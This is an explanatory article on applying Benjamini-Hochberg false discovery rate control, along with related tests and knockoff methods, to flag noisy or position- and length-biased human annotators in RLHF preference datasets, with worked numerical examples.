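# Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery rate control for flagging anomalous preference annotators

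## What does the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure do when hundreds of annotators are tested?

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) is a statistical rule for deciding which results to treat as findings when an analyst runs many tests at once. It limits the average share of findings that are false, whereas older methods try to avoid even one false finding. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced it in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, with a heart-attack trial as their example. It later became standard in genetics, where a laboratory may test thousands of genes on the same few samples. The arithmetic is the same for picking unusual members from any long list, including the annotators whom AI companies pay to say which of two model responses is better. No published study appears to have run BH on the annotators of a preference dataset, so the case for doing so rests on statistical theory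 and evidence from similar problems, such as crowdsourced ranking and hospital monitoring.

### Why a company would test its annotators

Developers collect these comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of fitting a language model to what people want from it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. Annotators compare or rank responses by some standard, such as helpfulness. If several annotators judged the same responses, the developers merge their judgments, for instance by majority. They use the results to train a reward model, which scores any response, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. When the data are pairs of responses, the reward model is trained to score the chosen response above the rejected one. An annotator's consistent preference, such as for long answers, therefore shifts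 the scores slightly, and the shift grows with the number of comparisons that person supplies.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, including favouring longer answers, favouring fluent but wrong answers, and drift in annotators' labels over time. According to Futurism, which drew on documents obtained by the magazine Inc., contractors also flooded a project at the data-labelling company Scale AI with gibberish, wrong information and machine-written text during 2023 and 2024. The project was meant to train Google's systems. But contractors can also be wrongly accused. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly visible spreadsheets that labelled Scale AI's workers "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and other files that named contractors who had been "mistakenly banned".

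The usual checks compare an annotator's answers with those of other annotators or with the answers to gold questions, which are comparisons whose right answer the company takes as known. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preferences often have no true answer. Practice varies a good deal. According to Coyne, OpenAI's InstructGPT project applied a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels. An Anthropic team of the same year did not filter on agreement and banned only a few people whose data were very poor.

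A fixed cut-off doesn't account for chance, which affects short checks more than long ones. If a company sets the cut-off at 75%, an annotator who agrees with the researchers 80% of the time in the long run will fall below it about one time in five on a check of 20 questions, and about three times in a thousand on a check of 500.

### From one test to three hundred

A p-value puts such results on one scale. The null hypothesis for an annotator is the statement that the annotator is sound in the respect that the test examines. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that statement is true. Take position bias, a tendency to choose a response because of where it appears on the screen. If the software places the two responses at random, an annotator without the bias picks the left one half the time on average, whatever the quality of the responses.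 Over 200 comparisons, chance alone gives such an annotator a split of 120 to 80 or worse about 0.6% of the time, so somebody who chose left 120 times has a p-value of about 0.006. (A person who guesses at random passes this test easily, and noise needs a different one.)

*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) defines a p-value as valid if, under the null hypothesis, it falls at or below any number c with probability at most c. A test at the usual threshold of 0.05 therefore has at most a one in twenty chance of wrongly flagging a sound annotator. That may be tolerable for a single test, but false flags can accumulate when the company tests every annotator.

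Suppose a company has 300 annotators. Of these, 270 are sound, and the other 30 each favour one side, left for some and right for others, choosing it 60% of the time over 200 comparisons. Testing everyone at the 0.05 level flags 13.5 of the sound annotators on average and about 24 of the biased ones. The company therefore flags 37 or 38 people, more than a third of whom are sound.

The classical remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. The chance of flagging even one sound annotator is then at most 270 × 0.05/300, or 4.5%, however the results depend on one another. But an annotator is now flagged only if their 200 comparisons split about 127 to 73 or more unevenly. About five of the thirty biased annotators meet this threshold, and the other 25 go unflagged.

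Benjamini and Hochberg argued that for many purposes, limiting the chance of any error at all is the wrong goal. Two mistakes are much more serious in a list of four than in a list of fifty. One of their examples is screening, in which a first round of tests picks candidates for closer study and too many false leads would waste the second round. An annotator check fits this description well if it leads to a human review, but less well if it leads straight to dismissal.

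Their measure is based on the false discovery proportion, the share of flagged annotators in one run who are sound. If V of the R flagged annotators are sound, the proportion is V/R, and it is defined as zero if the test flags nobody. The company can never observe this proportion because it does not know V. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of the proportion over imagined repetitions of the whole data collection. The company chooses q, the highest FDR it is willing to accept.

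### The procedure, step by step

With m annotators, BH runs as follows.

1. Compute a p-value for each annotator and sort the p-values from the smallest, p(1), to the largest, p(m).
2. Set a rising series of thresholds: q/m for the smallest p-value, 2q/m for the next, and so on, up to q for the largest.
3. Find the largest k for which p(k) is at most qk/m.
4. Flag the annotators with the k smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its threshold, flag nobody.

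Here is the calculation for ten annotators at q = 0.10.

| Rank k | p-value | Threshold qk/m | At or below it? | BH flags? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.08 | no | no |
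| 9 | 0.71 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | no | no |

The largest k that qualifies is 4, so BH flags four annotators. Bonferroni at 0.10 would use a threshold of 0.01 for every annotator and flag two.

BH flags the third annotator, even though 0.033 is above 0.03, because it in effect estimates the false share of each possible list. If the company flags everybody with a p-value up to t, it should expect at most m × t sound annotators on the list, and dividing by the length of the list gives a cautious estimate of the false share. A list that stops at the third annotator has an estimated share of 10 × 0.033/3, or 11%, which is too high. Stopping at the fourth lowers it to 10 × 0.038/4, or 9.5%, because the list grows by one name while the p-value cutoff rises only slightly. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their rule always picks the longest list whose estimated share stays within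 q.

As an example, Benjamini and Hochberg tested 15 outcomes from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. At the 0.05 level, Bonferroni found three significant differences between the treatments, and BH found those three plus the difference in deaths. In their simulations, BH's advantage over Bonferroni grew with the number of tests and the number of real effects. With four tests, half of them of real effects, Bonferroni found 62% of the real effects and BH found 70%. With 32 tests, all of real effects, Bonferroni found 42% and BH found 65%.

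For the 300 annotators above, a normal approximation gives these averages.

| Rule | p-value threshold | Biased annotators flagged, of 30 | Sound annotators flagged, of 270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each test at 0.05 | 0.05 | 24 | 13.5 |
| Bonferroni at 0.05 | 0.00017 | 5 | 0.05 |
| BH at q = 0.10 | about 0.006 | 16 | 1.6 |

Only a small part of the difference between the last two rows comes from the looser level, because Bonferroni at 0.10 would catch between six and seven. BH catches more because its threshold adapts to the data. The threshold loosens when many annotators have small p-values and stays close to Bonferroni's when hardly any do.

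The textbook use of BH closest to testing annotators is outlier detection. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) take a reference set of n ordinary cases and give every case a score for oddness. They compute each new case's p-value by adding one to the number of reference cases at least as odd and dividing the sum by n + 1. BH then decides which new cases to call outliers. A company could do the same with a reference group of trusted annotators, without a formula for how sound annotators behave, but the group would have to be large. With 50 trusted annotators, no p-value can be smaller than 1/51, so if the company tested 300 people at q = 0.10, BH would have to flag at least 59 of them or none.

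### Why the false discovery rate stays below the target

The 1995 theorem covers independent tests. If m0 of the m annotators are sound, the FDR of BH is at most q × m0/m, regardless of the others' faults. With 270 sound annotators out of 300 and q = 0.10, this bound is 9%. The company does not know m0, but the bound cannot exceed q.

Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a short argument for this. For a sound annotator i, let R(i) be the number of people BH would flag if i's p-value were 0 and everyone else's stayed the same. Whenever BH flags i, R(i) equals the actual number of flags, because lowering a p-value that is already under the final threshold to 0 doesn't move the threshold. So BH flags i as one of exactly r people when R(i) equals r and i's p-value is at most qr/m.

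R(i) depends only on the other annotators. If i's result is independent of theirs, the probability of both events is the product of the two probabilities, which is at most qr/m times the probability that R(i) = r. On a list of r names, a false flag on i adds 1/r to the false discovery proportion. Multiplying the two, the r cancels:

(1/r) × (qr/m) × P(R(i) = r) = (q/m) × P(R(i) = r)

Adding this up over every possible r gives q/m, since the probabilities sum to 1. Each sound annotator therefore contributes at most q/m to the FDR, and all m0 of them together contribute at most q × m0/m. A longer list of flagged annotators comes with a looser threshold, which makes a false flag more likely, but each false flag makes up a proportionally smaller share of the list.

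Independence was needed only to multiply the two probabilities. The faulty annotators' results may depend on each other in any way, as Benjamini and Hochberg remark, but a sound annotator's result must be independent of everyone else's. Annotators who share instructions and prompts may well violate that condition.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The FDR is an average over hypothetical repetitions, so controlling it gives limited assurance to a company that collects its data once. If the FDR is at most q, the false discovery proportion reaches a given value g with probability at most q/g, by an inequality that Hemerik sets as an exercise. At q = 0.10, the chance that half or more of the flagged annotators are sound could therefore be as high as 20%. No rule that sometimes flags people can cap the proportion in every run. If all 300 annotators are sound, BH at q = 0.10 still flags someone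 in up to one run in ten, and every flag in those runs is wrong.

Other methods keep the proportion of false discoveries below a chosen value with high probability, but they produce fewer findings. When Hemerik tested 31 possible predictors of house prices, BH at 0.05 selected 17, and a method that keeps that proportion to at most 10% with 95% confidence selected 10.

The FDR also applies to the list as a whole, so a manager would be wrong to tell a flagged annotator that there is a 90% chance he or she is at fault. In the example of the 300, an average of 9% of the flagged annotators are sound, but among those with p-values right at the BH threshold the share is about one in four. The gap would be much larger if the 30 bad annotators were blatant spammers with p-values near zero. Their presence would raise the threshold to about 0.011, and about three of the 270 sound annotators would fall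 under it by chance. The list of 33 would meet its FDR target, but if a supervisor set aside the 30 obvious spammers, the three annotators left to investigate would all be sound.

BH does not limit the number of misses either. In the example, it misses 14 of the 30 biased annotators, and it would miss nearly all of them with 50 comparisons per annotator instead of 200. An unflagged annotator may still be biased, because the test can miss a bias when it is small or there are too few comparisons.

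## Which tests tell a biased annotator from a noisy one?

BH uses only a list of p-values, so which annotators it flags depends on the null hypothesis being tested. If the null hypothesis is that an annotator agrees with gold answers at least 70% of the time, BH flags people who make many errors. It flags people with position bias when the null hypothesis is that an annotator's choices don't depend on which side of the screen a response appears on.

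Noise and bias also affect a dataset differently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that errors tend to average out as a dataset grows if they are independent and centred on the true preference. A persistent bias in one direction does not average out, even if every annotator works independently. The paper's suggestion that prolonged strain at work produces such a bias is still a hypothesis, but the point about averaging holds whatever causes the bias.

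### A model of a single choice

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a quality score and derives the chance of each choice from the difference between two scores. The chance is easiest to write as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing left divided by the probability of choosing right. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of 1 mean a 73% chance of choosing left. With three numbers for each annotator, the model becomes:

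log-odds of choosing left = reliability × (quality of left − quality of right) + position term + length weight × (length of left − length of right)

The equation combines parts that researchers have used separately. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the quality difference by a reliability parameter between 0 and 1. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) simulates labellers who give different weights to features such as correctness and verbosity.

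An annotator can be noisy, biased, or both. Noisy annotators have low reliability, while biased ones have a nonzero position term or length weight. Flattery or formatting could replace length.

Suppose annotators A and B each judge 400 gold questions, and the better response is on the left in exactly half of them. A agrees with the gold answers 60% of the time and chooses left 202 times. B agrees 70% of the time and chooses left 248 times. The company requires 70% agreement, so it expects at least 280 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 9.2. It expects 200 left choices for the position test, with a standard deviation of 10. Dividing the difference between each observed and expected count by the standard deviation gives the z-scores below.

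| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with gold answers | 240 (60%) | 280 (70%) |
| z against a 70% floor | −4.4 | 0 |
| Left choices | 202 | 248 |
| z against an even split | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Agreement when the better response is on the left | 60.5% | 82% |
| Agreement when it is on the right | 59.5% | 58% |

The agreement test flags annotator A but not annotator B, and the position test does the reverse. A's p-value for agreement is about 0.00001, and B's for position is about 0.000002. With 300 annotators and q = 0.10, the strictest BH threshold is 0.00033, so BH would flag A for agreement and B for position regardless of the other annotators' p-values.

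Annotator B's lean toward the left response barely changes the agreement rate because it raises agreement when the better response is on the left and lowers it when the better response is on the right. If every pair had the same quality gap, B's figures would imply a position term of about 0.60. Without that term, B would agree with the gold answers 71.5% of the time instead of 70%.

The last two rows of the table are a simple confusion matrix, which records how often an annotator gives each answer for each true preference. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate a matrix for every annotator without gold answers, using comparisons that several people have judged. Their algorithm infers the likely true preferences from everyone's answers, re-estimates each annotator's matrix from them, and repeats both steps until the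 estimates settle. They then average each annotator's rates of correct answers into one reliability score. This suits their purpose of weighting labels, but such a score would simply make B look better than A. A company that wants to find bias should compare the rows before averaging them.

To catch both faults, the company can run BH once on the agreement p-values and once on the position p-values. Each list then has an FDR of at most q, but the FDR of the combined list could reach 2q, because the false flags add up while the true ones may overlap. Running each list at q/2 avoids this. (Another approach fits all the position terms at once and picks out the nonzero ones with knockoffs, a method that uses decoy variables.)

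### Why the position test is exact

If a fair coin decides which response goes on the left, an annotator who ignores position picks the left one with probability one half, because they would choose the same response wherever it appeared. Their number of left choices therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value is exact whatever their taste or accuracy. The test needs neither gold answers nor the Bradley-Terry model.

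A test for left-right bias needs the software to choose at random, separately for each comparison, which response goes on the left. If the software always puts a newer model's response on the left, an annotator who rightly prefers the newer model will fail the test.

The company should also run the test on ordinary comparisons, because position bias has the most effect when the two responses are close in quality. B's position term of 0.60 would produce 65% left choices on pairs of equal quality, but only 53% on pairs so clear that an unbiased annotator gets 95% of them right. Gold questions usually have clear answers, so position bias is hard to detect on them.

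### Why a length test is harder

Position bias is the easiest bias to find and one of the less harmful. A reward model's input doesn't include where each response appeared, so if the sides are random, an annotator's preference for the left favours no kind of response and acts as extra noise in training. Length bias is more harmful because length is a property of the response itself, so a reward model can learn to score responses by it.

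But longer answers are often better, so nobody can say how often a sound annotator should choose the longer one. Software can't assign length at random either, because length depends on the content. People also differ in how much length they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found stable differences in the weight people gave to length in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Participants who asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. So for many of these people, a length weight reflects a preference they would openly state, and a test against a weight of zero would flag them for it.

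The test must therefore compare the annotator with gold answers or with other annotators. With gold answers, the company can collect 100 questions on which the longer response is better and 100 equally difficult ones on which the shorter is better. A noisy annotator does about equally badly on both sets. An annotator who gets 85 of the first set right and 60 of the second has an overall agreement of 72.5%, which clears a 70% floor. But the gap between the sets has a z-score of about 4. A gap also appears if the second set is harder, so the test depends on how well the two sets are matched.

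Comparing an annotator with colleagues on the same questions controls for difficulty, but it can't reveal a bias that the colleagues share. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for language models that judge in place of people, describes bias shared by the humans and the model as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations. Gold answers can share the bias too. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to mimic human judgments favour longer responses, so a gold set that a company picks with the help of a reward model may also favour them. One way to avoid this is to write pairs in which one response is a copy of the other, padded with text that adds nothing of value.

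### Tracing biased labels through the reward model

Min and colleagues use influence functions to look for bias in individual labels. An influence function estimates how a model's error on a chosen validation set would change if one training example counted slightly more. If the validation set contains only comparisons in which the preferred response is concise, the training labels that raise the error most are likely to be ones that reward length for its own sake.

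To test this, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In a second version, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response (the one that flatters the user or agrees too readily). They trained a reward model on each version and ranked the labels by influence. The chance that a flipped label ranked above an untouched one was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, while guessing would give 0.5. Other scoring methods reached about 0.6. Influence functions also beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were asked to judge the responses directly.

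They then applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. The method can work with as few as 50 validation examples, but these must resemble the training data. When the validation set came from a different dataset, the figure of 0.80 fell to 0.62.

The reviewers also judged 38 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be correct, so one high score is weak evidence against the person who gave the label. A company could test each annotator by averaging the scores of their labels and comparing that average with the averages of many random sets of the same size, drawn from everyone's labels on similar prompts. The p-value is roughly the share of random sets that look at least as harmful. With 300 annotators and q = 0.10, the test needs at least about 3,000 random sets for any p-value to reach the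 strictest BH threshold. Min and colleagues did not try this, and their flipped labels were not tied to particular annotators.

### Checking reliability with experts or repeats

An annotator who guesses has no consistent bias to detect, so a test for noise needs some standard of correctness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two. In one, an expert judges a sample of the annotator's comparisons. In the other, called self-consistency monitoring, the annotator judges some comparisons twice.

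In this model, an annotator attends to a share η of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. Even an attentive annotator chooses a given response only with probability p, the share of the population that prefers it, because people legitimately differ. Careful and careless annotators therefore produce similar data when p is close to 1/2 for most pairs.

The researchers derived a lower limit on the total error of any expert check, defined as the chance of passing a careless annotator plus the chance of failing a careful one. The limit may understate the error of a real check, because it covers even checks that use the true value of p for each pair. They computed it for four preference datasets, estimating p from reward models or existing scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reduce the error to a reasonable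 level. On Skywork, where most preferences are clear, far fewer would be enough. For an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would mean inspecting a few hundred of them, and a company that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead.

A simple expert check counts how often the annotator and an expert agree. They agree with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how clear the pairs are to both of them. If each would pick a particular response in a pair 70% of the time, c is 0.16, and a fully attentive annotator (η = 1) agrees with the expert only 58% of the time. If each would pick it 95% of the time, c is 0.81 and agreement rises to 90.5%.

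The formula for repeated comparisons is the same, with 1 − δ in place of c. An attentive annotator changes their answer on a repeat with probability δ/2, so if this probability is 5%, 1 − δ is 0.9.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on these values. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of catching someone who pays attention to only 80% of comparisons, and tests each person at the 0.05 level. By a normal approximation, it needs about 5,900 expert checks when c is 0.16, about 100 when c is 0.81, and about 50 repeated comparisons when 1 − δ is 0.9.

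Liu, Wang and colleagues find the same ordering more generally. With n checks, the smallest achievable error in estimating η is proportional to 1/(c√n) for experts and to 1/((1 − δ)√n) for repeats. Repeats are therefore at least as good whenever 1 − δ is at least c. Experts do better only if they are very sure of their answers and judge the pairs much as the annotator does.

Their null hypothesis is that the annotator is careless, the reverse of the one used so far, so a small p-value is evidence of good work. A company that ran BH on these p-values would get a list of approved annotators and a limit on the share of careless ones among them.

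The advantage of repeats holds only for noise, because inattentive annotators in this model choose at random, without bias. Someone who always chooses the longer response gives the same answer twice and gets a perfect score. So does someone who always chooses the left response, unless the software swaps the sides on the repeat, which makes that person contradict every earlier answer. An annotator who remembers the first answer can also copy it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency was systematic and directionally biased in two datasets, so it isn't always plain noise.

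*Users as Annotators* proposes a check that doesn't require experts or repeated questions, for users whose questions the company doesn't control. One response in each pair comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, and a user who picks the stronger model only half the time is probably guessing. In simulations with 400 users and 50 labels each, removing the least attentive users improved the model trained on the data when the stronger model gave the better response in 74% or 98% of comparisons. When the models were equally good, the method could not separate attentive users from careless ones. The check can also miss length bias, because a user who always picks the longer response looks attentive if the stronger model writes longer ones.

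### What makes a good gold question

Gold questions are the most common check of this kind. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language models favour their own answers when they act as judges, included attention checks, which were responses altered to deserve a low score. The researchers removed annotators who repeatedly failed these checks. The annotators' accuracy averaged 91% on 210 responses that a more experienced team had also rated.

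Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions. The answer should be certain, because a careful annotator and a guesser look alike on a question that divides people evenly. The question should also resemble the ordinary ones, or annotators may recognise it and take special care. The researchers suggest having experts review the comparisons a reward model is most sure about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

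They tested the second criterion on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid study participants. Each person chose the safer response in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions that carried a bonus. The gold questions looked like the rest for half the participants, while the other half saw the same two questions with an instruction to select a particular response. With the ordinary-looking version, people who got both gold questions right averaged 92.2% on the other seven comparisons, and the rest averaged 81.1%. With the instructed version, the averages were 90.3% and 83.3%.

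The ordinary-looking questions separated the two groups by 11 points and the instructed ones by 7. With 45 people in each half and seven comparisons per person, the four-point difference has a standard error of roughly five points or more, so the experiment is weak evidence that one kind is better. It does suggest that even two gold questions give some information about the rest of a person's work. The researchers recommend between a few tens and a hundred.

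### Tests of agreement with the crowd

Some public voting sites test whether a person votes like everyone else. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where volunteers compare the answers of two language models. Each new vote gets a p-value based on the share of past votes on the same pair of models that were at least as high on the rating scale. The site combines a user's p-values with Fisher's method, which sums −2 times their logarithms. It compares the total with a threshold at five randomly chosen moments, so that users can't time their behaviour to avoid detection. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, uses the same test and states the null hypothesis that the new vote is exchangeable with the past ones.

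Failing this test shows that a user votes differently from the crowd, but not that the user is noisy or biased. A careful person with unusual taste can fail, and a person who favors long answers passes if the crowd favors them too. A user who always clicks left can also pass if past users split evenly between the two models. A vote for either model then has a p-value of about 0.5 or more and adds at most 1.4 to the total, while the threshold grows by about 2 per vote.

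*3D Arena* (2025), a similar site for three-dimensional models, uses a binomial test to compare each user's votes with the community consensus and flags anyone with a p-value below 0.00001. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. If every account were sound, that threshold would flag 0.08 accounts on average, so the rule is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction at 8%. BH at q = 0.10 would have used a threshold of at least 0.00038 on the same p-values, since 31 of them were below that level. A strict rule makes sense for catching manipulation, which was the site's purpose, but a company using it to look for moderate bias would miss most of it.

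### How many labels a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it flags an annotator who has the fault. In the earlier example, the company has 270 sound annotators and 30 who favour one side. The table shows how many of those 30 the position test catches with BH at q = 0.10, estimated with a normal approximation.

| Comparisons per annotator | Caught if they choose their side 60% of the time | Caught if 55% of the time |
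|---|---|---|
| 50 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | about 3 | fewer than 1 |
| 200 | 16 | fewer than 1 |
| 400 | 28 | about 3 |
| 800 | 30 | 16 |
| 1,600 | 30 | 28 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many comparisons. The number of flagged annotators rises steeply because more small p-values also loosen the BH threshold.

Agreement tests are more expensive because every label needs a gold answer. Suppose an annotator agrees with gold answers 65% of the time, and the floor is 70%. A check of 100 gold questions, the most that Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest, has about a 9% chance of giving this annotator a p-value below 0.006, the BH threshold in the example with 200 comparisons. The company would need about 960 gold questions for an 80% chance.

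Choosing the right test matters even more. At the 0.05 level, the position test needs about 135 ordinary comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting B's lean. An agreement test would need about 5,700 gold questions to detect the drop from 71.5% to 70%.

Length weights are hard to estimate from short histories. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations, each with up to four responses to compare in the first round. Chen and colleagues found that this was too little data to estimate one person's weights well, although the differences between people were real. Full-time annotators supply far more data. If each made 10,000 comparisons, the position test would flag nearly everyone who chose one side 52% of the time, though a lean that small may not matter.

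## How well has false discovery rate control worked on people who compare pairs?

The closest precedent comes from crowdsourced ranking, in which many people compare two items at a time and a program merges their choices into one ranking. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) looked for annotators with position bias, with a target FDR of 10%. They used knockoffs, a method that needs no p-values, instead of BH. Their annotators judged faces, texts, pictures and colleges, but they chose left or right just as preference annotators do.

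The method is meant to catch two kinds of annotator. Some people, and bots posing as people, click the same side every time to collect the pay. Others judge clear pairs properly and click a habitual side only when a pair is confusing or they are tired. Anyone who reads through the clicks can spot the first kind, but the second is hard to see by eye.

### Real terms against fake ones

The model treats a left click as +1 and a right click as −1:

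choice = score of left item − score of right item + position term + noise

All annotators share the same item scores, but each has their own position term, which is zero for anyone without position bias. This model gives every annotator the same reliability, unlike the log-odds model described earlier.

Fitting the model directly would give nearly every annotator a nonzero position term, because chance alone makes left and right clicks uneven. Xu and colleagues therefore used the LASSO, a type of regression that penalises large terms. Under a heavy penalty, every position term is zero. As the analyst relaxes the penalty, terms enter the model one at a time, and those that explain the most tend to enter first. It is hard to know when to stop, because the usual ways of choosing the penalty give nonzero terms to too many sound annotators.

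Barber and Candès (2014) solved this problem for regression in general in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*. For each real term, the analyst adds a fake one, called a knockoff, which has no effect on the choices. In the version for annotators, the knockoff has the same correlations as the real term with the item scores and the other annotators' terms, but is otherwise as different from the real term as possible. The analyst then checks which of the two enters the model first. A biased annotator's real term usually enters well before its knockoff. For a sound annotator, neither term has any effect, so each is equally likely to enter first.

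The number of wins by fakes therefore estimates the number of false flags. Suppose that at some penalty 40 real terms have beaten their fakes and 3 fakes have beaten their real terms. Sound annotators should produce about equal numbers of each kind of win, so about 3 of the 40 annotators whose real terms won, or 7.5%, are probably sound. If a lighter penalty gives 50 real wins and 6 fake ones, the estimate rises to 12%, above a target of 10%. The method picks the lightest penalty that keeps the estimate within the target and flags the annotators whose real terms have won.

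Of the two versions, Knockoff+ adds one to the number of fake wins before dividing, and it controls the FDR itself. The plain version controls the average of a slightly different ratio, the number of sound annotators flagged divided by the length of the list plus 1/q. At q = 0.10, this adds ten to the divisor, which hardly matters for a list of 200. But if the list always had six names, the plain guarantee would allow an average of 1.6 sound annotators, or 27%. Knockoff+ can't produce such a short list at this target, because even with no fake wins its estimate for nine names is 1/9, or 11%.

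Knockoffs have some advantages over BH. The analyst doesn't need to know how large the noise is, and the guarantee holds even though the estimated position terms are correlated through the shared item scores. But the proof assumes that the noise is independent across choices, equally large for everybody and normally distributed, and the noise in a choice between left and right is not normal. Many sets of fake terms also satisfy the conditions, so two analysts with the same data could get different lists of names.

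### A simulation with 50 biased annotators

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on 150 simulated annotators, 50 of them biased, who compared 16 items. The sound annotators gave a wrong answer 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the time, and position affected the biased annotators' choices with the same four probabilities. They ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times with a target false discovery rate of 10%. They used both the LASSO and inverse scale space (ISS), a related technique that, unlike the LASSO, does not shrink the estimates towards zero.

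With ISS, the method found an average of 48.4 to 50 of the 50 biased annotators across the 16 settings. The actual FDR ranged from 9.7% to 12.6%, with an overall average of 10.8%, and was above 10% in 14 settings. An average this far above 10% is consistent with the plain version of the method, whose guarantee allows about 6.5 sound annotators in a list of about 55, or just under 12%. The LASSO did about as well as ISS.

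The detection rate is harder to explain. Sixteen items make 120 pairs. If each annotator judged every pair once, an annotator who let position decide 10% of the time would choose the favoured side about 66 times instead of 60. The standard deviation of that count is about 5.5, so a test on the clicks alone would catch very few of these annotators. Using the item scores can make the test more sensitive, but not by much when sound annotators are wrong 40% of the time. The method still found more than 48 of the 50 in that setting. Either the simulated annotators made many more than 120 comparisons each or the position effect was stronger than the stated probability suggests. A company with 120 comparisons per annotator shouldn't expect to catch nearly all the biased ones.

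### Four real datasets

Xu and colleagues ran the method on four sets of real comparisons, again at 10%. They published left and right click counts for the people it flagged, which is enough to run the exact position test described earlier on the same people. The last column of the table shows how many of them BH at q = 0.10 would also flag. These figures are minimums, because small p-values among the other annotators could only raise the BH threshold.

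| Question | Annotators | Comparisons | Flagged with knockoffs | Of these, flagged by BH on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which face is older? | 94 | 14,011 | 17 | 15 |
| Which text is harder to read? | 346 | 8,000 | 6 | 0 |
| Which version of a picture is better? (one picture of 15) | at most 342 | part of 52,043 | 20 | 18 |
| Which college is more attractive? | 340 | 8,823 | 36 | 22 |

Nobody knows which of these annotators were biased, so the actual false discovery proportions are unknown. Many of the flags are clearly correct. For example, one person chose the left-hand college 148 times out of 148, and another chose the left-hand face 191 times out of 200. The LASSO and ISS also picked the same people in all four datasets, but this is weak evidence that the flags are correct because both methods fit the same model to the same clicks.

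The true ages of the faces are known, so the ranking can be checked against them. After flagging annotators, Xu and colleagues estimated the item scores again with a position term for each flagged annotator, which corrects for that person's position bias without discarding their labels. Several faces of similar age changed places in the ranking, and the new order matched the true ages better. The researchers report this for a selection of close cases and do not give the accuracy of the whole ranking.

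In the picture dataset, all 20 flagged annotators leaned left, and 13 of them never clicked right. When Xu and colleagues went back to the platform, they found that it selected the left button by default, so a lazy annotator could submit answers without choosing anything. These annotators were careless, but their left bias came from the default, and a different form would have prevented it. By contrast, among the college annotators who clicked only one side, 12 always chose left and 6 always chose right. If all of a company's flagged annotators lean the same way, the company should check its software before investigating the annotators.

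### Where knockoffs and the position test disagree

The college list of 36 people includes three who made only one, two and three comparisons. Their p-values on the position test are 1, 0.5 and 0.25; the first is 1 because a single click on either side would be equally one-sided. Three others on the list have p-values above 0.10, including one who clicked left 13 times and right 9 times. BH at q = 0.10 can never flag anyone with a p-value above 0.10, because its loosest threshold is q. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the people they flagged may be sound, and a 10% target permits three or four errors on a list this size.

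The contrast is sharpest in the reading dataset, where six people were flagged but BH would flag nobody on the listed counts alone. The smallest p-value, about 0.0009, belongs to someone who chose left 19 times and right 3 times, and BH's first threshold is 0.1/346, or 0.0003. The other five have p-values between 0.003 and 0.06, and none of them meets its threshold either. The main reason is that these annotators made too few comparisons, averaging 23 each, against 149 for the faces. Somebody who made only six comparisons can't get a p-value below 0.031, so BH could flag that person only if it flagged at least 109 of the 346 annotators.

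This list must also have come from the plain version of knockoffs, because knockoff+ cannot flag fewer than ten people at this target. The six flags therefore have only the weaker guarantee, and the clicks alone are weak evidence for them.

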